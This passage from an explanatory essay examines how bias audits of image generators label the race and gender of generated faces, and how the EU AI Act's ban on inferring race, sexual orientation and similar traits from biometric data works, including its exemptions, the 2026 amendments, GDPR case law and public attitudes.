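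Some of this shift is justified, because clothes are good evidence of whether someone is stylish and some evidence of whether they are rich, and these judgments were among those that shifted most. Judgments of personality shifted less. The clothing pictures also showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so the wider view may account for part of the shift.

### What an audit of generated faces counts

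Image generators do the opposite and produce a face from words. When a user asks for "a nurse" or "a happy person", the generator has to give the person some appearance. To find out what kinds of people it tends to draw, auditors usually run a classifier on the pictures and count the labels.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men*, generated 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese models and classified them with FairFace. In six of the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces, a quarter of what Wei and colleagues would expect from an unbiased generator. Requests for sad or fearful people shifted the results toward white, middle-aged men.

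A generated face has no self-identified race, ancestry or official record, only a perceived race. The usual objection to classifiers, that they replace a person's own answer with a stranger's guess, therefore doesn't apply. Perceived race also suits the purpose of the audit, because an advertisement with only white faces excludes people through what its viewers see. Wei and colleagues accordingly describe their gender counts as a measure of how the models depict gender, not of anyone's identity.

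FairFace's counts are at best estimates of how the online workers who supplied its labels would have seen the pictures. It is also unreliable for some groups. Wei and colleagues tested it on the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of real people who reported their own race. It classified 90% of the faces correctly overall but did much worse on Latino and Indian faces, so they combined Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". In a small study, 19 human raters also often confused these three groups. Merging them makes the counts more reliable, but the share of "Others" could look normal even if a generator drew no Indians.

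Comparing the counts with population statistics is also a problem, because those statistics usually record how people identify themselves, while the classifier records how a face looks. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* makes this comparison for three generators, using prompts that mention places, occupations or surnames. It finds that Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresents faces that the classifier labels white, more than the other two do.

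Suppose a generator perfectly reproduced the faces of a town's 1,000 residents, 400 of whom identify as Latino. If the classifier correctly labeled 250 of them Latino and wrongly labeled 50 other people Latino, the audit would count 300 Latinos and report a shortfall of 10 percentage points, although the generated faces included every resident. Auditors could avoid this error by running the same classifier on photographs of the real residents and using those counts as the benchmark.

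### When the prompt supplies the correct answer

Another way to check a classifier is to tell the generator which race to draw. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) did this in October in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*. They needed a classifier to measure whether their method made the people in a generated group more diverse. They asked two generators for groups such as "three Black women", kept the pictures with the right number of faces, and treated the race and gender in the prompt as the correct labels.

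On 1,832 generated faces, FairFace's race labels matched the prompt 95.7% of the time and CLIP's matched 95.3% of the time. CLIP is a model trained on captioned images that can measure how well a picture fits a phrase. DeepFace, which had labeled most Black women as men in an earlier audit, matched the race in the prompt 87.7% of the time. For gender, FairFace and CLIP both matched the prompt more than 99% of the time.

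The 95.7% is the rate at which the generator and the classifier agree, and it doesn't show which one failed when they disagree. If the prompt asked for a Black woman and the generator produced a woman whom everyone would see as white, FairFace would be counted as wrong for labeling her white. The audit measures the picture, so this problem remains even if the prompt might settle the race of a generated person, who is fictional, in the way a novelist can make a character Black by writing that she is.

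High agreement could mean that the generator and the classifier both reflect how people see faces, or that the generator draws a stereotype of each race and the classifier recognizes it. CLIP's result is especially hard to interpret because both generators use versions of CLIP to process the prompt, so the same learned associations may influence both the image and its classification. FairFace is a better check because Kärkkäinen and Joo built it separately. The three classifiers largely agreed with one another, but they could all share a stereotype.

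The test was easier than a real audit. Prompts that name a race probably produce more typical-looking faces than prompts like "a nurse" or "a lawyer". The researchers also used only four races (white, Black, Asian and Indian), leaving out Middle Eastern and Latino people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. The 95.7% is good evidence that FairFace can detect whether a prompt naming one of these four races has changed a picture. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous faces, and it does not measure how accurately FairFace identifies the race of real people.

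### Similarity instead of labels

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, try to avoid claiming that a generated person has a race. They ask which group of real people a face most resembles, using the Chicago Face Database. CLIP turns each portrait into a long list of numbers, and the researchers average these lists for each of eight groups, such as people who identify as Black women. For a new image with the list *x*, they calculate its similarity to each group's average *a*,

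cos(*x*, *a*) = (*x* · *a*) / (|*x*| |*a*|),

which is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The image goes to the group with the highest similarity.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used this to study reward models, which score how good a generated image is and help developers improve generators. They started with pictures of people from different groups and adjusted them to get higher scores, using prompts that didn't mention race. Of the pictures that were not closest to a White group at first, 89% ended up closest to one with a reward model called HPS, and 76% did with another called ImageReward. Pictures that started out closest to a White group mostly stayed that way. When the researchers adjusted pictures to get lower scores instead, the non-White ones mostly stayed non-White, so the shift depends on which images the reward models score highly, not just on the editing.

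This method has a better foundation than the prompt, because the groups consist of real people in the database who stated their own race and gender. But their self-identification doesn't transfer to a face that resembles theirs. Abdel Magid and colleagues accept this and call the result "perceived similarity", which here is similarity as measured by CLIP.

The method also still gives each face a single label. It labels a face White if its similarity is 0.71 to White women and 0.70 to Latina women, and it must assign a Middle Eastern face to one of the four races in the database. Reporting all eight similarities would show how close the decision was.

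CLIP is not a neutral measure of resemblance, either. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) found that smiling affected how strongly CLIP associated a face with character words more than age did, and that lighting affected it about as much as age. If a reward model gives higher scores to brighter pictures, the brightness might affect which group a face seems to resemble. CLIP was also one of the reward models under study, and HPS is a modified version of it, so the measure is not independent of these two models. The shifts toward White are probably too large for these problems to explain entirely, but human judgments of the same pictures would be a useful check.

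Abdel Magid and colleagues considered measuring skin tone, which requires no racial categories. They rejected it because the results changed with the lighting in the generated images and ignored features such as hair texture. Skin tone is still useful as a second measure. *A Proxy-Based Method* also found that Imagen 4 Fast produced faces with lighter and more uniform skin tones, a pattern that a count of racial labels could miss.

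Sasha Luccioni and colleagues avoided assigning identity labels to individual faces in *Stable Bias* (2023). They generated some portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and others from prompts that named only a profession. They then sorted the first set into clusters of similar-looking images and checked which clusters the portraits for each profession resembled. If nearly all the portraits of chief executives fell into one cluster, while portraits of cleaners were spread over many, the generator's portraits of chief executives would lack variety, whatever race anyone assigned to them.

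Clustering measures variety without deciding what race any single face is. But to say who is missing, researchers have to describe the clusters, and the obvious way is to look at the genders and ethnicities named in the prompts that produced the faces. They would then be relying on the generator to follow those prompts faithfully, as Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön did when labeling individual faces. The clusters also can't be compared directly with population statistics.

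Some questions about generated faces can be answered by asking viewers. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön showed 65 people pairs of group pictures, one made with their method and the other made without it or with a competing method, and asked which group was more diverse. Between 88% and 91% of the judgments favored their method. The raters didn't have to assign a race to anyone, and their answers are direct evidence of what viewers see, but those answers don't show which demographic groups are still missing from the pictures.

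## The European Union's ban on inferring race and sexual orientation from biometric data

A generated face shows nobody in particular, so labeling it can't expose a real person's private life. When the person is real, European law forbids some inferences outright, however accurate they are. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use someone's face, voice or other biometric data to infer any of these characteristics:

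- race
- religion or philosophical beliefs
- politics
- membership of a trade union
- sexual orientation or sex life

The article's ban does not cover inferring sex, gender or age. It therefore does not stop an advertising screen from guessing whether a passer-by is a man or a woman, though it does prohibit guessing the person's sexual orientation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect, are the main guide to interpreting it. Courts don't have to follow them. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding and notes that each case needs its own assessment.

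### The five conditions

The ban applies only if all of these are true:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system, meaning that it assigns people to categories on the basis of their biometric data.
3. It categorizes people individually.
4. It does so based on their biometric data.
5. Its purpose is to deduce or infer one of the listed characteristics.

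The opening condition makes both the seller and the customer responsible. The Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Wang and Kosinski could therefore probably have built their sexual orientation classifier in Europe, subject to data protection law, but a company could not have sold it to advertisers.

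The legal definition excludes categorization that is a minor part of another commercial service and technically necessary for it. An online shop's filter that analyzes a customer's face to show how a product would look on them can qualify for this exception, because the filter has no use without the shop. A social network that sorts users by presumed sexual orientation to sell advertising can't, because the sorting isn't technically necessary.

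The ban applies only to systems that categorize people individually, so it doesn't cover software that describes a whole group without analyzing each member. But the European Commission counts "attribute estimation", such as counting people by age, gender or ethnicity from their faces, as individual categorization. If a shop's camera labels each customer only to calculate what share are Asian, deleting the labels afterwards doesn't obviously make the system legal. Dong and Wang's distinction between judging individuals and describing a group therefore matters little under the article.

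Biometric data includes people's faces and the way they walk or type, but not their clothes, accessories or social media activity. Names and addresses aren't biometric either, so the ban would not cover the method American regulators used to estimate borrowers' race. The ban also doesn't cover software that infers that a woman is Christian from the cross around her neck, but the Commission considers it illegal to infer religion from a tattoo.

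Because accessories are excluded, the seller of a sexual orientation classifier might also argue that the software responds to glasses instead of faces, as critics said of Wang and Kosinski's classifier. The seller would have trouble proving this, and the software would still be analyzing images of faces.

The purpose requirement exempts systems that pick up a characteristic by accident. A network that diagnoses pneumonia may encode patients' race, but its developers did not build it to infer race. A product sold to predict race from X-rays would probably be illegal.

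### Applying the rule

The first six rows of the table are based on the Commission's examples. The last two apply the same rule to systems from earlier cases.

| System | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infers race from a voice | Yes | Race is on the list |
| Infers religion from a face or tattoo | Yes | Religious belief is on the list |
| Infers sexual orientation from social media photographs to target advertisements | Yes | Sexual orientation is on the list |
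| Sorts people by skin or eye color | No | Doesn't infer a listed characteristic |
| Analyzes crime victims' DNA to find their origin | No | The Commission gives no reason |
| Labels lawfully acquired images by ethnic group to reduce bias | No | Exemption for datasets |
| Giggle's selfie check for gender | No | Gender is not on the list |
| Estimates race from a surname and address | No | No biometric data |

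The DNA example is the hardest to explain, because nobody can see origin in a DNA sample the way they can see a person's eye color. The Commission may consider origin different from race, or it may be relying on the exemption for police work.

The dataset exemption is meant to let developers check which groups are in a dataset and balance it. It would allow a European version of *Gender Shades* that sorted its test portraits by race. But the developer must have acquired the images lawfully, so the exemption doesn't cover a company that collected faces from the internet in breach of data protection law.

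The article also exempts "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which is more worrying. Taken literally, this could let police run cameras that flag members of a minority. The European Commission reads the exemption as covering only datasets that police acquired lawfully, and its examples concern sorting images of child sexual abuse to find victims and suspects. A separate EU law on police data also prohibits profiling that results in discrimination based on race or religion. It would therefore probably be illegal for ordinary police in the EU to use a system like China's Uyghur detectors.

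However, the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Its definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service" also cover only the Union, so a European company that built such a detector only for customers outside it seems to be outside the ban.

### When skin color stands in for race

The guidelines depend on a distinction between visible traits, such as dark skin, and inferred categories, such as Black. But a company that wants to treat people differently by race may not need to infer anyone's race.

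Suppose a town has 1,000 Black residents and 9,000 others, and 90% of the Black residents and 5% of the others have skin in the darker half of some scale. A nightclub installs a camera that turns away everyone in the darker half. If all the residents tried to enter, it would exclude 900 Black people and 450 others. The software would turn away nine in ten Black residents without inferring anyone's race, and a third of the people it excluded would not be Black.

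If the legal test is what the system outputs, the nightclub's camera is legal under Article 5(1)(g) because it reports only skin color. If the test is the nightclub's purpose, a regulator could argue that the owner is using skin color to infer race. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, asks more generally how the ban applies to systems designed to avoid an explicit inference while enabling similar outcomes.

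The second interpretation is better when there is evidence that the owner wanted to exclude Black people. But it fails for an owner who simply dislikes dark skin, who has no need to infer race. Discrimination law is the more natural remedy in that case, because it deals with how the nightclub treats people rather than what its software infers. The guidelines' distinction helps protect a dermatologist's software, but it doesn't stop someone from using a permitted measurement as a proxy for a forbidden one.

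### Software that only claims to work

The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that "claims to be capable of deducing" a person's race from their voice, so a company can't avoid the ban by admitting that its product doesn't work. This reading fits the article, which refers to a system's purpose and sets no minimum accuracy. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" also includes what providers say in their sales materials.

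This seems right, because a false label can do as much damage as a true one. A landlord who trusts a worthless detector of sexual orientation may still refuse a tenant. The approach also lets regulators act without first settling whether faces reveal sexual orientation. The European Commission bases the ban on human dignity, privacy and the risk of discrimination, which apply to accurate inferences too. In Dong and Wang's terms, the EU treats these predictions as illegitimate without deciding whether they are valid.

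The ban is harder to apply to an outright fake. Suppose an app asks for a selfie, ignores it and picks "gay" or "straight" at random. The app claims to infer sexual orientation, but its answer isn't based on biometric data, so it doesn't seem to meet the fourth condition. Consumer protection law would probably suit that case better.

### What counts as high-risk

Biometric categorisation that the ban doesn't cover can still be "high-risk". This is the Act's term for systems that companies may sell only after meeting additional requirements, for example on risk management, the quality of training data and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the category covers systems that infer characteristics protected by Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law,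 unless the ban applies. The Commission adds that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make it lawful, since it may still break other laws.

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an overview by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists categorization by ethnic origin, genetic data and health data as examples of high-risk AI. The GDPR protects "racial or ethnic origin", while the ban mentions only race. If ethnicity is separate from race, software that detects an ethnic group such as the Uyghurs might be high-risk instead of banned. That would be strange, because the line between race and ethnicity is unsettled. The US Census Bureau treats Latino as an ethnicity, for example, while FairFace treats it as a race.

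Voice analysis raises a similar problem. The draft guidelines describe software that analyzes an asylum seeker's dialect to work out their country and region of origin. The European Commission says this isn't biometric identification and refers readers to its separate guidance on categorization and migration. Inferring race from a voice is illegal, but if nearly everyone in a region belongs to one ethnic group, naming the region also reveals the applicant's probable ethnicity.

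This second tier also leaves out gender and age. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft guidelines confirm that assigning an age or gender to a customer from biometric data isn't high-risk, because Article 9(1) doesn't cover those characteristics. The firm's examples are personalized advertising and age checks, but the same reason would apply to a women-only app like Giggle that screened selfies in the EU. The app would face neither the ban nor the extra requirements for biometric categorisation, although a transgender woman it excluded could still bring a discrimination claim.

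### The 2026 amendments

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the group that includes biometric categorisation, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that has sold a particular model before that date can keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

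The amendments did not change Article 5(1)(g). They added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

The more important change for auditors is the new Article 4a, which allows organizations to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Previously the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Now it also allows it for organizations that use high-risk systems, and for providers and users of other AI systems and models. A company that scores applications for permits can therefore use such data to check whether its software is unfair to an ethnic minority, even if the software isn't high-risk.

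The permission is narrow. A company may use the data only when strictly necessary, and only if it:

- can't do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data;
- protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and restricts who can see it;
- doesn't let other parties have access;
- deletes it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended;
- records why it needed the data.

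The EU's data protection authorities had asked for limits like these in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that they wanted such processing to remain strictly necessary, clearly defined and subject to strong safeguards.

Article 4a makes it easier to obtain the data needed to monitor fairness, but companies don't have to use it to look for bias. One safeguard, which bars giving other parties access to the sensitive data, also seems to prevent a lender from handing applicants' answers about race to an independent auditor. The applicants could give their answers to the auditor directly, but Article 4a doesn't obviously cover an auditor that neither provides nor uses the AI system.

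Article 4a does not override the ban either. The dataset exemption allows a company to label the faces in a lawfully acquired test set by race. But a company that installed a camera to infer each job applicant's race on arrival would probably break Article 5(1)(g), even if it wanted the labels only to check for discrimination. Asking applicants their race would be more accurate and easier to defend.

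### Inferred data in the Court of Justice

Data protection law deals with inferences differently. Article 9(1) of the GDPR generally forbids processing sensitive data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Companies might hope to avoid this rule by inferring people's sexual orientation from other information instead of recording it.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law under which certain declarations of private interests, including the name of the person's partner, appeared online. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because the name, though not sensitive in itself, can reveal whether someone is gay.

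The Court went further in *Meta Platforms* in 2023, a case about the company's collection of data on people's activity across websites and apps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the ruling treats any processing that allows sensitive information to be revealed as processing of sensitive data. The Court added that it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct, or whether the company was trying to obtain it, so a company whose software wrongly labels a straight man gay can't defend itself by pointing out the mistake.

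This makes the GDPR broader than the AI Act's ban. The GDPR covers inferences from names, purchases and websites as well as from faces, whatever the company's purpose. The nightclub's records of skin color might count as sensitive data if they reveal people's racial origin, even though the guidelines allow software to sort people by skin color.

The GDPR is also weaker because people can consent to the processing. If a dating app asked users for explicit permission to infer their sexual orientation from their photographs, the GDPR might allow it, but Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible conflict, since the AI Act is not supposed to affect the GDPR, and asks for further guidance. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because an exception to the GDPR's prohibition means only that the GDPR doesn't forbid the processing,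 and another law can still forbid it. The Commission takes essentially this view in its 2025 guidelines.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the enforcement system as highly fragmented and decentralized.

No fine or formal decision under Article 5(1)(g) seems to be widely known, but this is weak evidence about compliance. Companies may have decided not to offer such products because of the ban, or authorities may not have looked for them. A small national case could also easily go unnoticed abroad, and people are unlikely to complain if they don't know that a camera has labeled them.

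### Should the ban be wider?

In a 2021 joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for much broader bans, including a general ban on using AI to recognize faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices and other human features in publicly accessible spaces. They also wanted to ban systems that use biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination.

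Their proposal had advantages. People can't easily refuse to show their faces in the street, and most would never learn that a camera had classified them. A broad ban would also have left less room for proxies, because the nightclub couldn't have installed its skin color camera. Including gender would have protected transgender and non-binary people, whom the final list leaves out even though gender classifiers misclassify them far more often than other people.

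But the same ban would have stopped some useful systems. It would have applied to Seeing AI, the Microsoft app that describes people to blind users, because the app works in public places. The Charter's list of grounds includes age, so taken literally the proposal would also have prohibited websites from estimating visitors' ages to keep children out. The Commission's examples of permitted uses, such as sorting patients' images by skin color to help diagnose cancer, suggest that lawmakers would have needed a long list of exceptions.

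Adding gender to the list in Article 5(1)(g) would be a smaller step, but it would treat using gender recognition to count women in films the same as using it to control a changing-room lock. A better rule might forbid using gender inferred from biometric data to decide what an individual may enter, buy or receive. That would cover the changing-room lock and Giggle's selfie check but still allow the film study.

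### Which inferences people accept

The public also seems to care about how software uses an inference. In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), Severin Engelmann and colleagues gave each of 3,745 people who were not AI experts one of two scenarios, in which software analyzed faces either to choose advertisements or to help decide whom to hire.

Participants accepted inferences about gender and skin color for advertising but not for hiring. In both scenarios, they rejected inferences about whether someone was trustworthy or likable.

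The researchers also collected 29,760 written explanations and found two main kinds of reasoning. Some people asked whether a face provides enough evidence for the inference. They might accept a label for skin color but reject one for trustworthiness, which isn't visible. Others asked whether the inference was relevant and would lead to good or bad results, so they might object to recording an applicant's skin color even if the software measured it perfectly. These roughly match the questions of validity and consequences that Jacobs and Wallach raise about any measurement.

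A survey can't show which inferences are valid, and people's answers about skin color don't show what they would think of software that inferred race. The results do fit parts of European law. The Commission's draft guidelines leave gender labels for advertising out of the high-risk category, while hiring is one of the Act's high-risk areas. Article 5(1)(g) differs because it forbids inferring the listed characteristics in a shop as well as in a job interview. That is easier to defend for sexual orientation than it would be for gender, since even an advertisement can reveal to a family or an employer that someone is gay.
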